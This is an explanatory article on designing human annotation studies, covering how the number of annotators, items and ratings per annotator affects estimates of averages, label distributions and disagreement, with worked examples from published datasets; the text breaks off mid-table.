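# How many annotators, and how many ratings from each: what human label data can reveal

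## Annotators, items and ratings

In human annotation, people label or score material such as comments, photographs or a chatbot's answers. Developers use the results to train and test machine-learning systems. Each person is called an annotator, or rater, and each thing they label is called an item, which could be a comment, a conversation or a pair of model answers.

Labels cost money, so anyone collecting them must decide how to divide a fixed number of ratings among annotators. Many annotators can rate a few items each, or a few annotators can rate many items each. The two plans may cost the same, but they support different conclusions.

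### The rating table

The ratings fit in a table with one row for each item and one column for each annotator. Each cell holds the label that the annotator gave the item. Annotators typically label only part of a dataset (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024, *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*), so most cells are usually empty.

Four numbers describe the shape of the table. N is the number of items, K the number of ratings per item, R the number of annotators in the pool, and T the number of ratings per annotator. Counting the filled cells row by row gives N × K, and counting them column by column gives R × T. In a balanced design, where every item receives the same number of ratings and every annotator gives the same number, it follows that

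N × K = R × T.

The share of cells with a rating in them is K/R, which equals T/N.

Suppose a team wants six ratings on each of 100 items, 600 in all. Very different pools can supply them:

| Annotators (R) | Ratings per annotator (T) | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 100% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |
| 600 | 1 | 1% |

Each item has six labels in all three designs, so the number of labels per row doesn't distinguish them. The designs differ in the columns, which show how many ratings each person gave. When six people rate every item, the design is crossed, and there is a long record for each person. When 30 people rate 20 items each, it is partly crossed. With 600 people, each person gives only one rating.

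The filled cells of a partly crossed table often form separate blocks, because organisers split the items into batches and give each batch to one small group of annotators. Annotators in the same block then have many items in common, but they may have none in common with annotators in other blocks.

### Why two labels differ

When two people label the same comment differently, the comment may be ambiguous, the people may differ in a stable way, or one of them may have answered inconsistently.

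*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of ambiguity. The researchers asked five annotators whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive, then read tweets on which the vote had split three to two. Many lacked the context needed to interpret them. For example, "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!" might be a threat or a joke between friends. Even people with identical standards would label such a tweet differently.

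Stable differences between annotators can produce disagreements that all run in one direction. HS-Brexit is a set of tweets about Brexit and immigration that six people labelled for hate speech. Three were Muslim immigrants in the UK, and the other three were a control group. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) reports that whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants labelled the tweet as hate speech and the control group did not. Ambiguity alone should have produced some splits in the other direction.

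Inconsistency covers slips of attention, wrong clicks and changes of mind. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two interchangeable annotators would disagree with each other about as often as with themselves, so on similar tasks a 25% disagreement rate is no evidence that two annotators differ.

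Each cause shows up in a different comparison. Ambiguity appears when many people label one item, and stable differences appear when the same people label many items. To see inconsistency directly, a researcher has to put the same item before the same person twice, and an ordinary rating table has room for only one label per cell. Without the repeat, a slip looks exactly like a settled but unusual opinion about that one item. (Later sections divide the variation in ratings into variance components, one for each source.)

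Annotators can also use a second round to judge the labels from the first, which can help tell mistakes from defensible readings. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a dataset built this way for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label, then judged whether the labels and explanations were valid.

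In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of their responses. The paper concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between individuals rather than from each person's own uncertainty. That is plausible, but a person can be sure of one answer today and equally sure of another next week. Only asking the same person the same question again would rule this out.

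Xu and Jurgens also list the task itself as a source of disagreement. Vague instructions, a confusing interface or a finer rating scale can all make labels differ more, through the causes above. For example, a vague instruction makes more items ambiguous and leads annotators to rely more on their own standards.

### Keeping the disagreement

The usual practice has been to collect three to five labels per item and merge them into one before releasing the data (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*). The merged label is a majority vote or a mean. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) traces this habit to a belief that each item has one true label, which annotators report with some error. On that view, disagreement comes from careless or biased workers, and averaging removes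 it.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, grants that a majority vote makes sense where people largely agree, as they might on whether a picture contains a bird. She objects to using it for questions such as whether a comment is toxic, and proposes the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in labels, as distinct from errors.

A merged label can hide more when annotators disagree often, and in some datasets they usually do. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues collected five toxicity ratings on each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. All five raters chose the same point on the scale for only 15% of the comments. (The team had deliberately picked more comments of the kind that divides people, so the figure for ordinary online talk would be higher.) In HS-Brexit,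 when the six annotators split three against three, the organisers of the 2023 competition drew the majority label at random. If a tweet divided the immigrants from the control group, its merged label is therefore random, and only the six separate labels show how each group rated it.

Contested tweets were, however, less useful for training in one experiment. Leonardelli and her co-authors trained one classifier on 900 tweets with unanimous labels and another on 900 with three-to-two splits. The first had an F1 score of 0.75 and the second 0.64, where F1 is a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. But F1 here measures agreement with a single label per tweet, and Plank complains that researchers keep scoring against such labels even after admitting that people differ.

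Quality control is a harder problem, because removing outliers to get rid of spam may also remove sincere opinions. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 annotators rate the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, a set called DICES-350. They then dropped 19 annotators for low-quality work, including some who had worked suspiciously fast and some who had given every conversation the same label. Dropping people for giving identical labels removes those who never read the conversations, but it would also remove a sincere annotator who found nothing unsafe. That annotator's ratings matter a good deal to anyone studying how far people differ.

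Studying individual annotators requires separate labels and a way to tell which ones came from the same person. When Leonardelli and her co-authors first released their tweets, under the name MD-Agreement, they left out the workers' identifiers so that no one could infer an individual's preferences or biases. The version for the 2023 competition has the same tweets and kind of label but includes identifiers, so only that version can be used to study individual annotators.

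### Four things to learn from ratings

A small invented example shows why the columns matter. Two groups of four people judge the same four comments, and 1 means "toxic".

| Comment | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dee | Eva | Finn | Gus | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

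Ana, Ben, Cem and Dee call half of the comments toxic on average, and so do Eva, Finn, Gus and Hana. Each group splits two against two on every comment. In the first group, Ana and Ben call every comment toxic and Cem and Dee call none toxic, while each member of the second group calls exactly two comments toxic. If a different person had given each rating in the table, this difference between the groups would have been impossible to detect.

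The simplest quantity a researcher may want to estimate is the population average over items, which here is the share of "toxic" labels that a specified population would give across all the comments. Estimating it requires a large R, but a small T is enough, because further ratings from one person largely reflect the same leanings.

A second quantity is the label distribution of one item, or the share of the population that would give each label to, say, comment 3. Estimating it requires many different people to label that item, so K and therefore R must be large, but T can be as low as one.

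An annotator's tendency is their probability of giving a certain label to an item drawn at random, and the tendency distribution is the spread of these probabilities across the population. In the example, Ana's observed rate is 1, Cem's is 0 and Eva's is one half. To recover the distribution, a study needs a large R to cover the population and a T of more than one to separate lasting differences between annotators from chance.

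Finally, one may want to predict how a person would judge an item they have not yet rated, such as a fifth comment for Eva. This depends mostly on a large enough T for Eva, although a larger R helps when other people have rated the same items and some of them resemble her.

"An item drawn at random" means an item from the collection at hand, and collections are seldom random samples of ordinary life. Leonardelli and her co-authors used five automatic classifiers to choose the tweets in MD-Agreement. All five classifiers agreed on about 92% of the available tweets, but the team took equal numbers from the unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two groups. Averages over MD-Agreement therefore describe unusually contentious tweets.

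### The shapes of existing datasets

Published datasets differ enormously in R and T, even where K is nearly the same. The table below includes three further datasets. GoEmotions (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) consists of Reddit comments that raters labelled for 27 emotions. D3CODE (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) contains judgements of offensiveness from 21 countries. Social Chemistry 101 (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) concerns "rules of thumb", short statements about what people expect of one another. Its figures in the table cover a much-used part of the dataset and come from *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026). The shares of filled cells and the values of T marked "about" are calculated from the other figures.

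| Dataset | Annotators (R) | Items (N) | Ratings per item (K) | Ratings per annotator (T) | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 (104 after checks) | 350 conversations | 123 (104) | 350 | 100% |
| HS-Brexit | 6 | 1,120 tweets | 6 | 1,120 | 100% |
| Social Chemistry 101, most-rated part | 100 | 400 rules of thumb | 50 | about 200 | 50% |
| GoEmotions | 82 | 58,009 comments | 3 or 5 | 2,576 on average | 4% |
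| MD-Agreement | 819 | 10,753 tweets | 5 | 66 on average | 0.6% |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 4,554 comments | at least 24 | 40, with control questions | under 1% |
| Reddit verdicts ("Social Chemistry") | 2,500 | 18,431 posts | 6.3 on average | 46.5 on average | 0.3% |
| Stanford toxicity data | 17,280 | 107,620 comments | 5 | about 31, in batches of 20 | 0.03% |

DICES-350 and MD-Agreement have similar numbers of ratings, 43,050 and 53,765. In DICES-350, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations. MD-Agreement has nearly seven times as many annotators and about thirty times as many items, with five ratings per item. In HS-Brexit, as in DICES-350, every annotator rated every item. Its six annotators each rated 1,120 tweets, which makes their individual habits easy to measure, but they are still a small sample of people.

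Averages of T hide wide variation between annotators. For MD-Agreement, Sarumi and colleagues report a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 144, so a few workers must have done a very large share of the labelling. For GoEmotions, the mean is 2,576 and the standard deviation is 2,292. Fleisig and colleagues warn that crowdsourcing platforms often don't limit how much one person can label, so a dataset may mostly reflect its busiest contributors.

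In the Stanford toxicity data, collected by Kumar and colleagues, the survey showed each participant a batch of 20 comments, and the same five people rated the whole batch. Five ratings on each of 107,620 comments make 538,100 ratings, so the average T across the 17,280 participants is about 31. Presumably some people took more than one batch. In D3CODE, five control questions with obvious answers were scattered among the 40 items. If they count towards the 40, each participant gave 35 usable labels, and the average item received about 33, well above the guaranteed minimum of 24 (three from each of eight world regions).

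Copies of a dataset can also differ from the original. The overview table of the 2023 competition lists six annotators per tweet for MD-Agreement, while the accompanying text and the original paper both give five. Lowmanstone and colleagues list 3.9, because they kept ratings from only 500 randomly chosen annotators in each large dataset.

The name "Social Chemistry" refers to two different collections. In the part with 50 ratings per item, *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) counts 100 rules of thumb from each of four sources, including an advice column and a Reddit forum for confessions. Lowmanstone and colleagues add that five earlier annotators had disagreed strongly about these rules. The dataset that Sarumi and colleagues call Social Chemistry instead consists of verdicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the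 wrong. Plepi and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, had treated the people who wrote the replies as annotators. These people chose which posts to answer, so even which items each of them rated reflects their opinions and interests.

The Reddit data also show how easily a later user can change the shape of a table. The full set has about 327,000 verdicts from 86,000 commenters, fewer than four each. Sarumi and colleagues kept only the 2,500 most active commenters, which raised the average T to 46.5 and made individual modelling practical. It also narrowed the annotators from a broad crowd to the 3% who post verdicts most often.

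## Choosing how many annotators to recruit for a population average

Suppose a team wants to know the average toxicity rating that a country's adults would give to a certain kind of comment. The team can ask only some of those adults about some of those comments, and a different sample of people or comments would have produced a somewhat different average. Recruiting more people, adding comments and collecting more ratings can each reduce this variation, but by different amounts.

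### The variance of an average

A common model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + annotator effect + item effect + rest.

Variation in ratings can be split into an annotator effect, an item effect and a remainder. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for 1,053 crowd evaluations of conversations about films. The annotator effect is how far one person's ratings tend to lie above or below everyone else's. A strict annotator, for example, tends to give lower ratings on every item. The item effect is how far one comment's ratings tend to lie above or below those of other comments, since some comments get high ratings from nearly everybody. The remainder contains one person's particular reaction to one comment, along with slips and changes of mind. These can't be separated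 if each annotator labels each comment only once.

Each part has a variance, which is its average squared distance from its own mean. Now take a balanced design and average all the ratings. Each annotator supplies T of the R × T ratings, so each annotator effect has a weight of 1/R, and averaging R independent effects leaves a variance of σ²(annotator)/R. Each item receives K of the N × K ratings, so by the same reasoning the items contribute σ²(item)/N. The rest is new in every rating, and its variance shrinks in proportion to the total number of ratings. If the team drew both annotators and items at random, the contributions add up:

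variance of the average = σ²(annotator)/R + σ²(item)/N + σ²(rest)/(N × K).

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the team's average and the true one.

More ratings from the same people can't reduce the annotator term, because they increase T but not R. If a strict annotator rates 1,000 comments, the team learns more precisely how strict she is, but not whether the people it didn't recruit are stricter or more lenient. Her extra ratings do reduce the remaining term, and they also reduce the item term if they cover new comments.

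We can take realistic variance components from a study of facial attractiveness by Hönekopp, in which 31 people judged photographs of 60 faces. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) reports that general differences between the judges made up 15% of the variance, differences between the faces 26%, judges' liking for particular faces 33%, and error 26%. The last two together make up the rest, as defined here, which was 59%. The table applies these shares to the previous section's example of 600 ratings of 100 items, with the total variance of a single rating set at 1.

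| Annotators (R) | Annotator term | Item term | Rest | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0250 | 0.0026 | 0.0010 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.0050 | 0.0026 | 0.0010 | 0.09 |
| 600 | 0.0003 | 0.0026 | 0.0010 | 0.06 |

Going from six annotators to 30 nearly halves the standard error with no extra ratings. Going from 30 to 600 reduces it by about another third. With 600 annotators, the comments account for two-thirds of the remaining variance, so a team at that point should look for more comments.

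Which terms belong in the formula depends on what the claim covers. If the 100 comments are a fixed benchmark and the claim covers only them, the item term drops out. The annotator term drops out only when the annotators are the entire population of interest, as a company's own moderators might be.

### What repeated ratings are worth

With item variance set aside, one number describes how much annotators matter. The intra-annotator correlation, ρ, is σ²(annotator) divided by σ²(annotator) + σ²(rest). If σ² stands for that sum, the variance of the average is

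ρσ²/R + (1 − ρ)σ²/(R × T) = σ²/(R × T) × [1 + (T − 1)ρ].

The factor σ²/(R × T) is the variance the average would have if all R × T ratings were independent. The bracketed term is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

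This table shows the calculation for 10,000 ratings with ρ = 0.1. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a yes-or-no label when about half the population would choose yes.

| Ratings per annotator (T) | Annotators (R) | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | ±1.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 | about 5,263 | ±1.4 points |
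| 100 | 100 | 10.9 | about 917 | ±3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100.9 | about 99 | ±9.8 points |

A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible, and with ten ratings each it costs a little under half of the effective sample. With 1,000 ratings each it costs 99% of it. (The last margin is also too small, since the usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes a larger sample of people than ten.)

As T grows, the effective sample size approaches R/ρ but never exceeds it, so each annotator is worth at most 1/ρ independent ratings. Ten annotators with ρ = 0.1 have a ceiling of 100, and the team in the bottom row is already within one independent rating of it. Solving the same formula for T shows that one person must supply n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) ratings to be worth n₀ independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, nine ratings from one person are worth five independent ones, 81 are worth nine, and no number is worth ten.

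The design effect formula also assumes that everyone does the same amount of work. For unequal workloads, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* recommends the average workload as a reasonable approximation. This works when the differences are mild but is badly wrong when a few people do most of the labelling. The exact version replaces T with the sum of the squared workloads divided by the sum of the workloads, which weights each annotator by the number of ratings they gave. In MD-Agreement, the average annotator rated 66 tweets, but Sarumi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 144, so the corrected figure is about 380. At ρ = 0.1, this raises the design effect from 7.5 to 39. The dataset's 53,765 ratings would then be equivalent to about 1,400 independent ones, compared with 7,200 if calculated from the simple average.

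### How strongly annotators differ in practice

The value of 0.1 is close to the one implied by a gambling task in *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020), in which 504 people repeatedly chose between good and bad decks of cards. Choices had a standard deviation of 0.15 between people and 0.47 within a person, which makes ρ about 0.09. The researchers resampled the data to find designs with equal statistical power, meaning an equal chance of detecting a real effect. Two hundred people making 40 choices each gave about the same power as 400 people making five each. Halving the number of people therefore required four times as many choices in total, 8,000 instead of 2,000. Increasing the number of choices per person from 40 to 100 added very little power.

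Judgements of offensive language seem to depend more on who is judging. In POPQUORN, 262 people each rated the offensiveness of about 50 Reddit comments, drawn from a set of 1,500. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa's *Who and What?* (2026) reran an earlier analysis of how these ratings varied with gender, race, age and education. The original model had a term for each comment but none for each annotator, so it effectively counted 50 ratings from one person as evidence from 50 people. In that model, 14 of the 16 demographic coefficients were statistically significant. Adding an annotator term barely changed the coefficients, but their standard errors became about three and a half times as large and none remained significant. For instance, Black annotators rated comments about 0.18 points higher than the reference group in both models, but the standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160.

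We can estimate ρ from those standard errors. A person's race is the same in all 50 of their ratings, so the full design effect applies to comparisons by race. Squaring the factor by which the standard error grew gives a design effect of nearly 13, which implies a ρ of about 0.24 with T near 50. The groups may well differ in how they see these comments, but 262 people split among so many categories are too few to tell.

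The correlation looks higher still for chatbot safety. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed 101,286 ratings that 252 people gave to 1,340 conversations. Its simplest model has only annotator and conversation effects, which are about equally large. They are measured on an underlying scale of perceived danger, where the residual variance is 1. The paper reports standard deviations in exponentiated form, and converting them back gives an annotator variance of about 0.71 and a ρ of about 0.42. On that scale, the ceiling for 252 people is about 600 independent ratings, compared with the more than 100,000 collected. Correlations between the raw labels (safe, unsure or unsafe) are probably weaker, but even if ρ were half as large, the ceiling would be only about 1,200.

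These annotators came from India and the United States, and the team deliberately recruited a varied group. A more uniform pool might therefore have a lower ρ, but it would also represent fewer people.

A team with a plausible range for ρ can work out how many people to recruit. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) considers a test of whether people prefer one AI model's answers to another's. If the better model wins 56% of comparisons, the test needs about 731 independent judgements to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Lee calls such figures best-case limits, since dependence between judgements can only make detection harder. Again setting item variance aside, the team needs 731 × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/T] annotators.

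| Ratings per annotator | Annotators needed, ρ = 0.1 | Annotators needed, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 731 | 731 |
| 10 | 139 (1,390 ratings) | 271 (2,710 ratings) |
| 50 | 87 (4,350 ratings) | 230 (11,500 ratings) |
| Unlimited | at least 74 | at least 220 |

A team that recruits 50 people can't reach the target under either value of ρ, however many ratings each person gives. Increasing the ratings per person from one to ten greatly reduces the number of recruits needed, but increasing them from ten to 50 reduces it far less, especially at the higher ρ. Which row is cheapest depends on the cost of a recruit relative to a rating. Pandita and colleagues found that significance tests that track annotators across items also require more annotators.

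### When the items are too few

The same limit applies to items. With N fixed, the variance of the average can't fall below σ²(item)/N, even if everyone in the country takes part.

Judd and colleagues show how this affects an experiment that compares two kinds of item, such as comments about two ethnic groups. Every participant rates both kinds, and the true difference between them is half a standard deviation. In their plots, statistical power levels off below 100% as the number of participants grows from four to 4,096. If item differences make up 30% of the variance, their formula gives a maximum power of roughly 20% with eight items in all and roughly 70% with 32. Thousands of participants can measure the eight comments almost perfectly, but the four comments of each kind may still be unusual examples.

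According to Judd and colleagues, many psychologists expect that enough participants will always rescue a study. They cite a survey of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 items. Annotation projects often have the opposite imbalance, with many more items than annotators. HS-Brexit, for example, has 1,120 tweets and six annotators. When annotators and items vary about equally, enlarging the smaller sample helps more, since adding ten people greatly improves a panel of ten but barely changes a panel of 300. When one source varies much more than the other, it is better to sample that source more heavily.

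How organisers assign items to people also affects the precision of the average. Judd and colleagues consider 30 people who can each give 15 ratings, for a total of 450. If everyone rates the same 15 items, Hönekopp's variance shares give a standard error of 0.15 for the overall average. Splitting the people into three groups of ten, each with its own 15 items, triples the number of items and lowers the standard error to 0.11. Giving every person a different set of 15 lowers it to 0.08. The last plan gives the most precise average, but it requires 450 suitable items, which may not exist, and with only one rating per item it can't show whether people disagree about any of them.

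### Estimating the components from a pilot

All these calculations need values for the variance components, and a team planning a new task won't have them. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, provides a way to estimate them. The researcher runs a generalizability study, or G-study, usually on a small crossed table, to estimate the components. In a decision study, or D-study, the researcher then puts those estimates into a formula to predict how reliable the results would be with other numbers of annotators and items. The D-study requires no new data, so it can cover designs that nobody has run.

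In a crossed table with one rating per cell, the estimates come from mean squares, which measure the variation from each source. The mean square for annotators is N times the variance of their average ratings. Those averages would differ by chance even if the annotators had identical standards, and the mean square for the rest measures how much. To estimate σ²(annotator), subtract the mean square for the rest from the annotator mean square and divide by N. The estimate is negative if the averages happen to differ less than expected by chance. A variance can't be negative, so the convention is to record zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does in a study of automated essay scoring.

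The theory usually expresses its predictions as a reliability between 0 and 1, which is the share of the variance in the final scores that reflects real differences between the things rated. In a simulated example from Kishore (2026), *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, three people score 120 written requests by learners of English. The variance is 0.871 between the requests, 0.145 between the raters' general standards and 0.391 for the rest. One rater's scores have a reliability of 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391), or 0.69. Averaging three raters' scores divides the 0.391 by three and raises the reliability to 0.87.

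That calculation omits the 0.145 for differences in the raters' standards. This is correct for ranking the requests, because every rater scored every request and a strict rater lowers all the scores equally. It would be a mistake for a population average, because a strict panel makes the average too low. Including the 0.145, also divided by three, reduces the reliability from 0.87 to 0.83.

A pilot with few raters can give very poor estimates. Kishore's example also has three AI models acting as raters, and the estimated variance between their general standards is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval is wide because the sample size for this estimate is three, even though the models gave 7,200 scores in total. Someone interested only in those three models could treat them as fixed, which raises the reliability of one design from 0.93 to 0.98 without new data, but the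 higher figure applies only to judgments by those models.

### Three annotators and eight systems

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, used generalizability theory to audit their own benchmark. Eight language models had each expressed the emotion of Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then each rated, from 1 to 5, how well every model's emojis fitted each of 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings.

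The three annotators' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, which gives an estimated population average of 3.51. The margin of error would be about 0.03 if the ratings were independent, but it is 1.9 when we treat the annotators as a sample of Bangla speakers, so the interval covers most of the scale.

The benchmark was meant to rank the systems, and an annotator who is strict with all of them doesn't distort the ranking. Annotators who favour different systems can, and statisticians call this a system-by-annotator interaction. One of the three annotators gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another gave no detectable bonus. The systems averaged between 2.6 and 5 emojis per sentence. For the first annotator, the number of emojis alone therefore made a difference of about 0.8 points between the extremes, more than twice the gap of 0.34 between the best and worst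 systems' overall scores.

Sadab and Sakhawat tested the system differences with an F statistic, which divides the mean square for systems by a mean square for chance. A value near or below 1 means that chance could explain the differences. The system mean square was 11.85. Dividing it by the residual mean square, 0.64, gives F = 18.62, very strong evidence that these three people, taken together, rated the systems differently. Dividing it by the mean square for the system-by-annotator interaction, 20.25, gives F = 0.59, which is no evidence of a difference. The second test is the right one for claims about Bangla speakers in general, because another panel would have had its own favourites.

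Of the 28 pairs of systems, a conventional test over sentences finds 19 significantly different, but a test that treats each annotator as one observation finds none. All three annotators agreed on the better system in only five pairs. The abstract says that removing any one annotator changes the winner, but the paper's results show this for only two of the three.

The paper then uses a D-study to estimate how many annotators the ranking would need. It estimates the present reliability at 0.336 and projects that 27 annotators would raise it to 0.8, a conventional threshold, and 70 would raise it to 0.9. These projections depend on how much the systems truly differ, and the data give no positive estimate of that. The usual method subtracts the interaction mean square (20.25) from the system mean square (11.85), with a small adjustment for sentences, and the result is negative. If that result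 is recorded as zero, the predicted reliability is zero for any number of annotators.

One can reproduce the published figures by treating the plain variance of the eight average scores, about 0.012, as the true variance between systems. This tends to overstate the true variance, because the averages also reflect the three annotators' tastes. If all eight systems were equally good, three annotators with tastes this varied would typically produce about 1.7 times the observed variance. The estimate of 27 annotators therefore has little support. A rough 95% upper limit on the true differences between systems would lower the requirement to about a dozen annotators, while the best estimate of those differences implies that no number would be enough.

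Sadab and Sakhawat are right, however, that more sentences can't replace more annotators. The interaction's contribution to the error depends only on the number of people, so extra sentences don't reduce it. Even with the generous variance, having three annotators rate an unlimited number of sentences would raise the reliability only from 0.336 to about 0.35.

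## Choosing how many annotators rate each item

A team can estimate a population's average toxicity rating precisely while knowing very little about how people see any one comment. How much it learns about each comment depends on K, the number of people who label it. With a fixed budget, a larger K means fewer comments, so the team has to decide how much it needs to know about each one.

### The sampling error of one item

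Suppose a share p of the population would call a comment toxic, and K people drawn at random from that population label it. The share of "toxic" labels among them varies from one draw to the next, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/K).

The last column of this table gives the chance that a label with a true share of 10% doesn't appear at all.

| Labels per item (K) | Standard error, p = 50% | Standard error, p = 10% | 10% label missing |
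|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 17 points | 73% |
| 5 | 22 points | 13 points | 59% |
| 10 | 16 points | 9 points | 35% |
| 30 | 9 points | 5 points | 4% |
| 100 | 5 points | 3 points | under 0.01% |

Five labels give a poor estimate of how a population would judge a single comment. If the population is evenly divided, five annotators will split four to one or vote unanimously 37.5% of the time. If 80% of people would call the comment toxic, five annotators will agree unanimously about a third of the time. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. For an evenly divided comment, a margin of ±10 points at 95% confidence takes about 96 labels.

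When there are more than two possible labels, one can add up the squared errors of all the shares. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, give the expected total for K independent labels as (1 − Σh²)/K, where h is each true share. For shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, this is 0.54/K. They used the formula to work out how many human labels a panel of 32 language models could replace. On three language tasks, the panel's average answers were as far from the human distribution as two to four random human labels would be. They extrapolated that adding more models of the same kind would never take the panel past the equivalent of four human labels.

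The standard error holds for one item even if its annotators also label other items. But the design effect from the previous section applies to an average over items that the same people labelled.

### Why small samples distort entropy and distance

Label shares are correct on average, because errors in either direction cancel out over many samples. This isn't true of most measures of disagreement. Entropy, a common one, is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each label's share. It is 0 when everyone gives the same label and 1 when two labels split evenly. With one label per item, the measured entropy is always 0, whatever the population thinks. With a few labels, it is still too low on average, because a sampling error toward agreement lowers entropy more than an equally large error toward an even split raises it.

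Distances between distributions, by contrast, are too large. If a model correctly predicts that 50% of people will call a comment toxic, five labels can't split evenly, so the prediction will look wrong by at least 10 points. This table shows both effects for an evenly divided comment.

| Labels per item (K) | Average measured entropy (true value 1) | Average apparent error of a perfect prediction (true value 0) |
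|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 25 points |
| 5 | 0.83 | 19 points |
| 10 | 0.92 | 12 points |
| 30 | 0.98 | 7 points |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4 points |

Measured entropy underestimates disagreement when each item has few labels, and adding items doesn't fix this. If annotators were evenly split on a million comments, with five labels each, the average measured entropy would still be 0.83 bits instead of the true value of 1. A dataset with three labels per item will therefore appear to have less disagreement than one with 100, even if the same population labelled the same comments.

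Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is especially sensitive to missing labels. It is Σ h log(h/q), where h is the share of people who chose each label and q is the predicted share, so it becomes infinite if q is zero for a label that some people chose. With five labels per item, the estimated share for a view held by 10% of people will often be zero.

We can measure disagreement without bias by estimating the chance that two random annotators would label an item differently. For any K of two or more, the estimate is the share of pairs among the K labels that differ. A three-to-two split has ten pairs, of which six differ, so the estimate is 0.6. For a comment that divides annotators evenly, these estimates average 0.5, the true value, even at K = 2. Each estimate is still very noisy, but averaging over more items gives a more precise result.

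### Where three to five labels came from

Most datasets have far fewer labels than these tables recommend. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace the habit of collecting three to five labels per item to *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?*, a 2008 paper by Snow, O'Connor, Jurafsky and Ng that evaluated non-expert labels for language tasks. They object that the number comes from work on machine learning in general and that nobody chose it specifically for evaluating models.

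Three to five labels per item are often reasonable for finding one correct answer. If each worker is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But with five labels, the estimated share of people who would choose that answer has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so the three-to-five guideline doesn't suit a team that wants the distribution of answers.

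Small panels can also be enough for testing whether a language model can replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes one such test and recommends three annotations per item, on at least 100 items, because the results were stable across panel sizes. The test gives one verdict about a model over a whole dataset and doesn't need an accurate distribution for any single item.

### Training a model on label distributions

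A developer may want a model that predicts how people's labels for an item would be split. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how many labels per item are needed to train such a model. Kohli used ChaosNLI, a natural language inference dataset with 100 annotations for each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Each annotation labels the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither.

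Kohli drew 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 labels for each of 2,179 training items and trained a small language model to predict the share of each label. For comparison, another version was trained on only the majority label. The test used 467 other items, with all 100 labels as the reference. For each number of labels below 100, Kohli did 25 runs, pairing each of five random starts for the model with each of five draws of labels.

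The most important scores here are KL divergence and entropy correlation. KL divergence measures how far the predicted shares are from the human ones, so lower is better. Entropy correlation measures whether the model is more uncertain about items that divide people more, so higher is better. The percentages show how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100 labels each K achieved.

| Labels per item | KL divergence | Improvement achieved | Entropy correlation | Improvement achieved |
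|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
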